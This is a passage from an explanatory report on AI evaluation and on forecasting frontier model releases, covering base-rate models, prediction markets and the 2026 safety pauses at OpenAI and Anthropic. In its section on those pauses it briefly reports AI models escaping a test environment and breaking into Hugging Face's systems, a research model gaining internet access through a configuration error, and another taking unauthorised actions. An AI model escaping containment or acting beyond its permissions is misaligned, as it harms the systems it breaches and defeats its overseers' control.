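Training detectors on every version did not fully solve the problem. Running 23 separate detectors together caught nearly all the rewrites but wrongly flagged one human author in eight. A single detector trained on all 23 versions rarely flagged human authors but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. These errors matter because a leading computer science conference used a commercial detector in 2026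 to reject 178 submissions to one of its tracks without review.

Kadam compared 66 published techniques for improving AI-written code on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, to test whether they still worked on current models. The techniques aim to make code easier to maintain, faster or more secure, for example by having the model criticise and revise its own work.

Still, 51 of the 66 techniques improved on a single attempt by the model. But many of them call the model several times, which costs more, so Kadam compared them with the simpler method of spending the same budget on several programs and keeping the best. Only one technique beat this by more than the margin of error, and 22 did worse. With 66 comparisons, one or two such wins would be likely by chance.

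Some findings held up better than others. Checking the code with an analysis program and sending the results back to the model still reduced the number of problems the program counted, but an AI judge rated the resulting code lower for every model. Simply asking for high-quality code increased maintenance problems. One old warning still applied, because in one security test the best current systems wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

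Kadam's comparison was also tougher than those in many of the original studies, so the results do not prove that newer models made the techniques obsolete. Repeated attempts might have beaten the same techniques in 2023. However, weaker models gained more from the techniques than stronger ones, which suggests that the benefits shrink as models improve.

### What a fair comparison must record

A reader can judge a comparison between two versions only if it includes:

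- the exact snapshot of each model, whether the researchers used the API or an app, and any requests that another model answered
- the date, time and time zone of each test
- the reasoning effort, tools, scaffold, full prompts and number of attempts
- the result for every question, with both versions answering the same ones

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a longer, 13-item checklist. Neither list settles which model's prompts to use, but running both sets of prompts on both models would. Tursio would have had to test GPT-4-32k with the new prompts as well. If it had also passed every test, the new prompts would have been better overall, but if it had failed some, each model would have needed its own prompts.

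Researchers also have to run the tests while both models are available. Once OpenAI had shut down GPT-4-32k, nobody could repeat Tursio's tests on it through OpenAI's API. The model used in a two-year medical trial could easily be shut down before the trial ends.

Repeating a whole study for every release would be too expensive. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* suggests choosing a small set of questions in advance, including the ones most likely to change the conclusion, and running only those on the new model.

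Results for each question are especially useful here because a total can hide new failures. Suppose an old model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 85. The new model may have fixed eight mistakes and made three new ones, and a company that relies on those three answers would be worse off. The sample is also too small to prove that the new model is better. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur about 23% of the time.

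## Estimating when the next release will come

A forecaster can use the gaps between past releases to work out how often they happen (the base rate) and estimate when the next one will come. At their 2025 rates, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would together have released 12 to 14 flagships in 2026 up to 5 December, and they released 13. The method was less reliable for single companies and particular dates.

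### A constant chance every day

Anthropic's flagship releases in 2024 and 2025 span 630 days from first to last. There are seven gaps between releases, with a mean of 90 days, if upgrades are counted, and six, with a mean of 105 days, if only models with new names are counted.

The simplest model assumes that a release is equally likely on every day. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. If the mean gap is m days, the chance of at least one release within t days is:

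chance = 1 − e^(−t/m)

With a mean of 90 days between releases, the chance of a release within 60 days is 1 − e^(−60/90), or 49%. For questions about a new version number, the mean is 105 days and the chance is 44%.

In this model, Anthropic has a 49% chance of releasing a flagship within 60 days. Dividing 60 by 90 gives 0.67, which is the average number of releases in 60 days. It is higher than the chance of a release because some 60-day periods contain two or more. The chance reaches 50% at 62 days, before the 90-day mean, and 63% at 90 days.

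### Why the time already waited matters

In the constant-rate model, the chance of a release doesn't depend on the time since the last one. The chance of a release in the next 60 days is 49% whether the latest Claude is one day old or four months old.

Anthropic's record doesn't fit that assumption, because every gap between its releases in these two years lasted at least 55 days. If the six releases between the first and the last had fallen on random days, the chance of all seven gaps being that long would be (1 − 7 × 55/630)^6, or 0.3%. In the new-name count, which has one fewer gap, the chance is 2%.

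A more general test divides the standard deviation of the gaps, which measures how far they typically lie from their mean, by that mean. This ratio would be about 1 for a constant-rate process and 0 for a perfectly regular one. Anthropic's standard deviation is 30 days in the upgrade count and 73 days in the new-name count, giving ratios of 0.33 and 0.70. OpenAI's ratio is 0.41, and Google's is about 0.67 under either counting rule.

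Regular gaps between releases make sense for a company that has to train and test each AI model first. A suitable statistical model is one in which the chance of a release starts low and rises with time. One such model divides each gap into k stages, each with the same constant rate of completion. Slow stages tend to offset quick ones, so more stages make the gaps more regular, and the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is 1/√k. A ratio of 0.33 therefore requires nine stages, and with a mean gap of 90 days, each stage lasts ten days on average. The stages do not correspond to actual steps in Anthropic's work.

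The chance that no release has come after t days is the chance that fewer than nine stages have finished. Writing x for t/10, that is:

chance of no release = e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x⁸/8!)

The table gives each model's chance of a release in the next 60 days.

| Days since the latest flagship | Constant-rate model | Regular-gap model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 15% |
| 30 | 49% | 54% |
| 60 | 49% | 82% |
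| 90 | 49% | 92% |
| 120 | 49% | 95% |

On 31 December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was 37 days old. By 1 March 2026, 60 days later, it would be 97 days old. The formula gives a 98.6% chance that a gap lasts at least 37 days and a 36.8% chance that it lasts at least 97 days. Because the gap had already lasted 37 days, the chance of a new flagship by 1 March was 1 − 0.368/0.986, or 63%.

Counting only new names gives a ratio of 0.70, which needs only two stages, and a mean of 105 days, and the chance falls to 47%. The difference comes entirely from whether the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 counts as a release. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, 36 days into the period, but one release is far too little evidence to choose between 47% and 63%.

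### How much a handful of releases can tell

Both models treat the mean gap as known, although it is estimated from a few releases. A lab that released five flagships in a year could have a true rate well above or below five. A lab with a true rate of three a year has about an 18% chance of releasing five or more, and a lab with a true rate of eight has a 19% chance of releasing five or fewer.

The gamma-Poisson model allows for this by averaging over all the rates that could have produced the observed number. If a lab released n flagships this year and its unknown rate stays the same, the chance that it will release k next year is:

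chance of k releases = C(n + k − 1, k) / 2^(n + k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula assumes that the forecaster knew almost nothing about the lab's rate beforehand. It also gives the chance of throwing exactly k tails before the nth head in a series of coin tosses.

For a lab with five releases this year, the chance of exactly five next year is C(9, 5)/2^10, which is 126/1,024, or 12%. The average forecast is still five, but the lab has an 80% chance of releasing between two and nine flagships. If its true rate were known to be exactly five a year, that chance would be 93%.

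Uncertainty about the release rate matters less over short periods. With seven gaps in 630 days, assuming a constant rate gives a 49% chance of a release within 60 days. Allowing for uncertainty about that rate lowers the chance to 1 − (630/690)^7, or 47%.

The range of two to nine is probably too wide for a lab with regular gaps and a stable pace, since regular gaps make yearly totals vary less. But the labs' pace changed between 2024 and 2025.

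### Allowing for a change of pace

Anthropic's mean gap of 90 days combines a slower period with a faster one. The four gaps after Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 68 days. Using that mean in the regular-gap model, still with nine stages, raises the chance of a release by 1 March 2026 from 63% to 88%. Which past gaps are included therefore affects the estimate more than the refinements to the formula do.

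Dropping old gaps leaves less evidence, so a compromise is to keep them but give each gap 70% of the weight of the one after it. Anthropic's weighted mean is then 73 days, or five releases a year. The 70% is a matter of judgement. A lower figure makes the estimate respond faster to changes in the pace of releases, but also makes it easier for one unusual gap to distort it.

Extending the trend is riskier. A straight line fitted to Anthropic's seven gaps falls by 12 days with each release. It predicts a gap of 41 days for the first release of 2026, when the actual gap was 73, and a negative gap by the fifth. A trend that shrinks the gap by a fixed percentage each time would never reach zero, but using one would still mean assuming that whatever had sped up the lab would continue to do so.

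The regular-gap model's estimates need a different correction after a long silence. Once a gap has lasted four months, the model's estimated probability of a release is close to 100%, because Anthropic's gaps never lasted much longer. But a lab may also be silent because it has cancelled a model or changed direction, as Meta did during its 368-day gap.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a lab is following its usual 90-day pattern and a 10% chance that it has moved to a slower one with a mean gap of a year. Each day without a release makes the slower pattern more likely. The chance of a release in the next 60 days is 75% on day 60 after the last release and 80% on day 90, but it falls to 68% on day 120, 43% on day 150 and 23% on day 180. Other reasonable choices for the 10% and the one-year mean would change these numbers a great deal, but the chance would still rise and then fall. A forecaster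 who keeps raising the estimate as the wait goes on will be badly wrong if the model has been cancelled.

### Testing the 2025 rates on 2026

The forecasts in this test use only releases up to 31 December 2025. The test period runs to 5 December 2026, which is 339 days, or 93% of the year. At the same pace, a lab that released five flagships in 2025 would release about 4.6 (5 × 339/365) in that period. The ranges come from the gamma-Poisson model, adjusted for the shorter period, and each has about an 80% chance of including the true number of releases.

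| Developer and counting rule | Releases in 2025 | Expected by 5 December 2026 | 80% range | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, both rules | 5 | 4.6 | 2–9 | 5 |
| Anthropic, both rules | 5 | 4.6 | 2–9 | 6 |
| Google, new names | 3 | 2.8 | 0–4 | 2 |
| Google, with upgrades | 5 | 4.6 | 2–9 | 2 |
| All three, new names | 13 | 12.1 | – | 13 |
| All three, with upgrades | 15 | 13.9 | – | 13 |

All 13 models had new names, so the actual total is the same under both rules. The new-name forecast was off by an average of 0.8 releases per company, and the upgrade forecast by 1.5. The whole difference came from Google, which upgraded Gemini 2.5 Pro twice in 2025 without renaming it but didn't upgrade a flagship that way in 2026.

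Every result fell within its range, but this was an easy test because the ranges are so wide. Anthropic's total excludes Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which ranked below its best model when released. Including both would raise the total to eight, which is still within the range.

Comparing the forecast with other simple forecasts is more informative. The table also includes a forecast based on the average of 2024 and 2025, and one that assumes each lab's yearly total would rise by as much in 2026 as it did in 2025.

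| Forecast | New names: total | New names: average error per company | With upgrades: total | With upgrades: average error per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate as 2025 | 12.1 | 0.8 | 13.9 | 1.5 |
| Average of 2024 and 2025 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| 2025 plus the same increase again | 18.6 | 1.9 | 20.4 | 2.5 |
| Actual | 13 | – | 13 | – |

The latest year's rate did best under both rules. The two-year average gave too much weight to the slower pace of 2024, and the rising forecast included an acceleration that did not happen. With only three companies and one year, the latest year's rate could easily have narrowly beaten the two-year average in the upgrade count by luck. The rising forecast failed more clearly, because it overestimated the total by more than five releases.

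The 2025 rates also matched shorter periods reasonably well. Thirteen releases a year imply a 66% chance that at least one of the three labs will release a flagship in any given 30 days, and fifteen imply a 71% chance. Eleven consecutive 30-day periods, counted from 1 January 2026, had ended by 5 December. Nine of them contained a release, using Epoch AI's dates of 23 April for GPT-5.5 and 9 July for GPT-5.6. The two empty periods were 1 to 30 January and 30 July to 28 August. If the true chance were 66%, at least nine of eleven periods would contain a release about 22% of the time.

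### Where the regular-gap model failed

Anthropic's gaps in 2026 were 73, 70, 42, 12, 84 and 69 days. A fair way to compare the two models is to calculate the probability each assigns to these gaps, using the nine-stage version and the 90-day mean from the end of 2025.

For five of the six gaps, the regular-gap model gave about 28 times as much probability to the actual outcomes as the constant-rate model did. But the sixth gap was 12 days, and the regular-gap model put the chance of a gap that short at about 1 in 200,000, compared with 12% in the constant-rate model. Over all six gaps, the constant-rate model gave the outcomes about 100 times as much probability as the regular-gap model did.

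The 12-day gap separated Claude Opus 4.8 from Claude Fable 5, the first model in a new tier above Opus. Two tiers can each follow a regular schedule and still release models at almost the same time, which the regular-gap model cannot represent. OpenAI's two lines had a similar effect in 2025.

A forecaster can protect against such surprises by combining the models. Giving 80% of the weight to the regular-gap model and 20% to the constant-rate model would have beaten the constant-rate model alone by a factor of about four. Good weights are easy to choose in hindsight, but any mixture of this kind would have avoided the 1-in-200,000 estimate.

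Google, by contrast, took longer than its overall release rate would suggest, with 236 days between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon. At a constant five releases a year, the chance of such a long wait after any one release is only 4%. At the new-name rate of three a year, it is 14%. The wait is less surprising at the new-name rate because that rate already reflects a 238-day gap between version numbers in 2025.

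### What OpenAI's pauses did to its release dates

Using a base rate means assuming the future will resemble the past, but in 2026 the labs began to hold back work for safety reasons. The first pause at OpenAI followed an incident in July in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had stopped some of its training.

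OpenAI's pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, according to the company's 18 August statement, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. The largest planned run of this training was still on hold at that point, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and the hacking ability of the company's next model, Astra, as signs of growing risk.

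OpenAI was also slowing the release of Astra itself, Axios reported on 7 August in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards before release.

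Yet GPT-6 Astra came out for a limited group on 3 September, 56 days after GPT-5.6, and wider use soon followed. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, demand for Astra had led OpenAI to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Even counting to 11 September, the gap was 64 days, shorter than OpenAI's 2025 average of 74. Astra might have come out earlier without the slowdown, but OpenAI had not published a date that would show how much earlier.

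The second pause began later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, at most 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

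The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and OpenAI still released as many flagships by early December as in all of 2025. This is partly because a pause in training delays models that are months from release, while nearly finished ones can still go out, so the delay may show up in 2027. Short pauses are also hard to detect from release dates, because the gaps between OpenAI's flagship releases in 2024 and 2025 had a standard deviation of 34 days.

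Permanent checks could affect release dates more than short pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release. A model now needs a review before each new stage. Each review can delay a launch, and a failed one can stop it.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic also stopped some training in the summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had paused work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's next flagship, Fable 5.1, came 84 days after Fable 5. That was its longest gap of the year, but it had taken longer twice in 2025, so the pause may have had little effect on the timing.

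The measures Anthropic announced on 30 November go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that companies should slow down enough to make development safe. Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

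This delay can only affect models that were still some time away from public release. Anthropic had been training the Claude 4 models for at least 142 days before it released them. If the next generation takes as long and pre-training starts on 1 January, Anthropic would release it in late May at the earliest. Anthropic may be faster now. According to ABC News, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic had released only six flagships by early December, compared with five in 2025, so faster research does not lead to proportionally more releases.

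Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). While the pause lasts, the chance of a new public flagship from Anthropic is close to zero, regardless of the gaps between past releases. Anthropic could still offer a model to selected organisations, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, but that would not count as a public release.

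A forecaster must then estimate both when the pause will end and how soon a release will follow. Anthropic's mean gap in 2026 was 58 days. On 5 December 2026, 26 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.2, the constant-rate model alone would give a 64% chance of a new flagship by 3 February 2027. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Anthropic will lift the pause during those 60 days, and that if it does, it will do so halfway through. The constant-rate chance of a release in the remaining 30 days is 40%, so the overall chance falls to 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If Anthropic already has a finished model waiting, it could release it as soon as the pause ends, and the overall chance would be closer to 40%.

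The 40% chance of an early end to the pause is an invented figure, and the release record provides no basis for improving it. Investors at least put no immediate pressure on Anthropic to change course. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news, and they closed 15.9% higher that day.

### What government vetting would change

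Governments could make such delays compulsory. Amodei's essay proposes laws built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. The tests would be mandatory, and the last principle includes "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" until safety has caught up. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* is milder, calling for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release.

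By early December 2026, California's SB 53 law required large developers to assess catastrophic risks, but Congress had not required testing before release. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that federal AI legislation had largely stalled but that its prospects could improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January. The White House might still resist a bill.

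The effect of a government review on release rates would depend on how the review worked. If every review took 30 days and a lab could have several models under review at once, only the first gap between releases would grow. A lab that normally released five flagships a year would release about 4.6 in the first year and then return to five. If the government reviewed one model per lab at a time and took 90 days for each, no lab could release more than about four a year. A review that permanently blocked one model in five would cut the rate from five a year to four.

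Labs would probably also change how they release models. If each release required a long review, a company would have good reason to combine several small improvements into one version, and the gaps between its 2025 releases would then be a poor guide to how often it released a new model. A law that applied only above a certain level of capability could instead encourage frequent small releases just below that level.

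## How forecasters and prediction markets did on GPT-5 and GPT-6

Most early forecasts gave a release date for GPT-5 that was too early, while the first forecasts for GPT-6 gave one that was too late. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, people estimate when an event will happen, and the platform combines their estimates. Metaculus describes its combined estimate as a time-weighted median. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, so a price of 84 cents implies a chance of about 84%. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold mostly uses play money.

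### GPT-5 came later than expected

Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) opened on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the final median forecast from 1,229 forecasters was 14 August. This close match is weak evidence of foresight, because by then most people expected the model within weeks. The forecasters also gave a 25% chance to dates up to 30 July, which had already passed, probably because some had not updated their answers.

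Earlier forecasts are a better test. The Manifold medians in the table are estimates based on the market's monthly probabilities, treating each day within a month as equally likely.

| When people made the forecast | Platform | Median date for GPT-5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| by 31 December 2023 | Metaculus, conditional question | 25 August 2024 | 347 days early |
| September 2024 | Manifold | about 11 February 2025 | 177 days early |
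| December 2024 to March 2025 | Metaculus | 5 July 2025 | 33 days early |
| spring 2025 | Manifold | about 20 June 2025 | 48 days early |
| July 2025 | Manifold | about 16 August 2025 | 9 days late |
| at the close | Metaculus | 14 August 2025 | 7 days late |

The 2023 forecast comes from Metaculus' *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023). Forecasters had to assume that a deepfake attempt would make major news that year, a condition that had little to do with OpenAI's schedule. At the end of 2023, they expected GPT-5 in 238 days, but it took 585.

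People who answered a different conditional question expected GPT-5 much later. Their median release date, assuming that a member of Congress introduced a bill to limit language models in 2023, was 17 November 2025, 102 days after the actual release. A bill might slow OpenAI down, but merely introducing one would hardly delay a model by the 449 days between the two medians, so the difference more likely shows how little the forecasters knew.

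Metaculus' own scores are consistent with this. A forecast that spreads the probability evenly over all the available dates gets a baseline score of zero. The community forecast, which combines many individual forecasts, scored 7.0 on the main question, only slightly better than that, and −3.1 on the deepfake question. It did much better compared with individual forecasters. Its peer score on the main question was 59.2, where zero is average.

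In September 2024, traders in Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* put the chance of a release before March 2025 at 62%. In spring 2025, traders in another Manifold market, *When will GPT 5 be released?*, favoured May, at 29%, and gave August, the correct month, only 10%. By July, traders in the first market gave August a 51% chance.

Some correct forecasts were easy to make. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a platform run by the research organisation RAND, asked whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the public in 2023. The crowd's final forecast in *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* was 2%, and OpenAI did not release it that year. But GPT-4 had only come out in March 2023, and Altman had denied that work on GPT-5 had begun. A 20% forecast would also have looked sensible, because the outcome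 was only 1.2 times as likely under the 2% forecast as under the 20% one (0.98/0.80).

### A press report about summer 2024

In March 2024, Business Insider cited two people familiar with OpenAI as saying that the company was on track to release GPT-5 in the middle of the year, probably in summer. It also reported that some business customers had already seen demonstrations. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 this summer (2024) as BusinessInsider claims?* (2024) let people bet on the predicted release date. It resolved "no" on 1 September, 340 days before GPT-5 came out.

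The report may have described OpenAI's plans accurately, but it also said that OpenAI was still training the model and had no fixed date for finishing the safety tests, either of which could cause a delay. One trader who bet against a summer release wrote, "I trust the article but a delay seems totally possible." It's also unclear which model the customers saw, and people argued online over whether the report meant an incremental update such as GPT-4.5.

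### GPT-6 came sooner than expected

Metaculus user exmateriae (2025) posted *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* on 22 August 2025, fifteen days after GPT-5 came out. That autumn, the median forecast was 6 May 2027 with 15 forecasters, 9 March 2027 with 16, and 27 May 2027 with 17. In a group that small, one or two people can move the median by weeks.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 187 to 266 days before those medians. Depending on when they answered, the forecasters had given a 25% chance of a release by 26 September, 27 October or 11 November 2026, all later than the actual date.

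The gaps between earlier whole-number versions would have misled a forecaster even more. OpenAI released GPT-4 about 1,020 days after publishing GPT-3, GPT-5 after another 877 days, and GPT-6 after 392. Averaging the first two gaps would have given a forecast of March 2028 for GPT-6, eighteen months too late. The second gap was 14% shorter than the first, and assuming the next would shrink by the same percentage would have given the end of August 2027. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) also lists the 16 months from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Including that gap gives an average of 26 months and a forecast of October 2027.

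The Metaculus forecasters did better than all three of these calculations. They correctly expected a shorter gap than either of the previous two, but the actual gap was even shorter than they predicted.

A single date also hides how uncertain a forecast based on two gaps between releases should be. If the average gap is the same but the daily chance of release is constant, GPT-6 had a 34% chance of arriving within 392 days, so its early release would not be surprising.

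### What traders paid in 2026

The Polymarket prices in the table come from Orrery, a site that tracks that market.

| Date in 2026 | Market | Release deadline for GPT-6 | Implied chance | Released in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Manifold | before 1 June | 14% | no |
| 25 April | Polymarket | 30 June | 31% | no |
| late April | Polymarket | 31 December | 84% | yes |
| May | Manifold | before 1 June | 9% | no |
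| mid-August | Polymarket | 31 August | 11% | no |
| mid-August | Polymarket | 30 September | 43% | yes |
| mid-August | Polymarket | 31 December | 84% | yes |
| 2 September | Kalshi | before 1 October | 88% | yes |

In April 2026, traders on Orrery predicted the timing of GPT-6's release remarkably well. They put the chance of a release by the end of June at 31% (*Will GPT-6 be released by June 30, 2026?*) and by the end of the year at 84% (*Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026?*). Spreading the difference evenly over the second half of the year gives a median of about 4 September, one day after the actual release. Getting within a day was luck, but traders had the right season more than four months ahead.

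Forecasts then moved away from the actual release date. By mid-August, the prices in Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?* implied a median in mid-October, though the release was only two to three weeks away. The price for September had fallen by 13.5 cents in a day. The doubts were reasonable, because OpenAI had slowed Astra's release earlier that month. However, only $287 of the December contract changed hands in 24 hours, and prices in a market that thin can reflect the views of a handful of people.

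Prices also moved with version numbers. In the week to 25 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the price of a contract on GPT-6 being released by June fell by 13 cents, because a new decimal version made a whole-number version within ten weeks less likely.

### Betting on a name

OpenAI chooses the number in a model's name, so a forecast about "GPT-6" is partly a forecast about branding. The Information, as cited by Hari, reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI had not decided whether to call Astra GPT-6 or make it another GPT-5 model, such as GPT-5.7. If it had chosen GPT-5.7, GPT-6 would have come later, and the Metaculus median of March 2027 might have been about right.

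OpenAI had reason to call Astra GPT-6, though it could have chosen another name. It built the model with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 processors, and its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Kalshi traders could bet on when OpenAI would release a model "called GPT-6 or greater" or on when it would release Astra under any name. On 2 September, the day before the release, contracts for a release before October traded at about 88 cents in the GPT-6 market and 98.5 cents in the Astra market. Since nobody expected a GPT-6 that was not Astra, these prices implied an 89% chance (0.88/0.985) that OpenAI would use the name.

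That morning, the GPT-6 contract had traded as low as 17 cents while the Astra contracts stayed at 93 cents or more, so the implied chance of the GPT-6 name had been about 18% at most. Hari found no statement from OpenAI that could explain the reversal. Hari also asked six AI models to estimate the chance of the name without showing them the prices, and their median estimate was 39%. The AI models were closer to the truth than the morning traders but further from it than the afternoon traders.

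People who write forecasting questions have tried several ways of dealing with names:

| Question | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, GPT-5 in 2023 | GPT-5, or GPT-4's successor under another name | an update such as GPT-4.5 |
| Manifold, GPT-5 in summer 2024 | GPT-5, or possibly a comparable leap if OpenAI drops its numbering | GPT-4.5 |
| Manifold, month of GPT-5 | GPT-5, or the next flagship if OpenAI has clearly abandoned that name | GPT-4.5 |
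| Polymarket, GPT-6 | any product named GPT-6, or a recognised successor to GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 or similar |
| Manifold, GPT-6 before June 2026 | a model that OpenAI's staff consistently call GPT-6 | any other model |
| Kalshi, Astra | a model named Astra, or the model OpenAI disclosed on 1 August 2026 under any name | any other model |

The o1 models showed why such rules are necessary. In September 2024, a Manifold trader asked whether o1-preview counted as GPT-5. It didn't under the rule for the question on GPT-5's release month, because OpenAI had restarted its numbering but promised more GPT models. By December 2024, GPT-4o and the two o1 models had achieved about 69% of the eventual gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on Epoch's index, so people who had expected a large leap by early 2025 were more accurate about the technology than about its name.

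Another solution is to ask about ability and ignore names. The Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) did this in *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* The question resolved to 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. The median of 49 forecasters was 16 November 2024, six months too late, whereas forecasts from the end of 2023 for a model named GPT-5 were almost a year too early.

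But a question about ability can be hard to settle, because someone has to decide what "significantly" means. Metaculus did not settle this one until 8 August, 87 days after the release.

The markets also differed on what counted as a release. On 3 September, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra only to a limited set of organisations. Notebookcheck reported that the rollout reached subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan a day later, though not in their ordinary chat window. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st, 2026?* required only that "some users" have commercial access, while Polymarket's GPT-6 rule excluded private access. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Oct 2025?* required that most existing paying customers be able to use the model if OpenAI restricted access. Traders who agreed about what OpenAI would do could therefore still expect different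 answers on different markets.

### Prices that may contain leaks

A market price can be accurate because a trader already knows the answer. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that a handful of accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. The traders did not necessarily have inside information, since The Verge had published OpenAI's target of 9 December several days earlier.

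OpenAI fired an employee over prediction-market trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a report in Wired. OpenAI did not disclose what the employee had bet on. The financial data firm Unusual Whales separately flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including some on GPT-5's release date. It looked for signs such as new accounts and large bets, which cannot prove that a trader had private information.

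Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes 13 accounts that bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's web browser. All 13 were opened within 40 hours of the launch. Bets like these can make a market's price more accurate just before a release, but they don't show whether outsiders can predict a release months ahead.

### Too few releases to measure skill

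GPT-5 and GPT-6 are only two events, however many questions people asked about them. Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024) closed with a median of 12 August 2025, five days after the actual release, and the final forecast in Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) was 99.9%. The same release settled both questions, along with Manifold's whole series of monthly questions, so these apparent successes are not separate tests of skill.

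Two misses do not prove that forecasters were overconfident. A well-calibrated forecaster, one whose probabilities match how often things happen, should find the true date between the lower and upper quartiles half the time. GPT-5 fell outside that range in the 2023 deepfake forecast, and GPT-6 fell outside it in the autumn 2025 forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss both of two independent releases 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). The errors also went in opposite directions, so they are not evidence that forecasters generally expect models too early or too late.

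Suppose a forecaster's ranges were meant to contain the true release date 50% of the time but did so only 30% of the time. An evaluator would need about 40 independent releases to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level.

In one larger study of AI forecasting, the foundation Open Philanthropy (2023) took 111 questions about AI progress that it had commissioned from Metaculus and analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. It compared accuracy by subject, number of forecasters and how far ahead people were forecasting. A similar test for model releases would need questions about many companies, with forecasts recorded at fixed times, such as 90 and 180 days after each company's previous flagship. Otherwise people will mostly remember forecasts from the final weeks, when the answer is easiest to guess.
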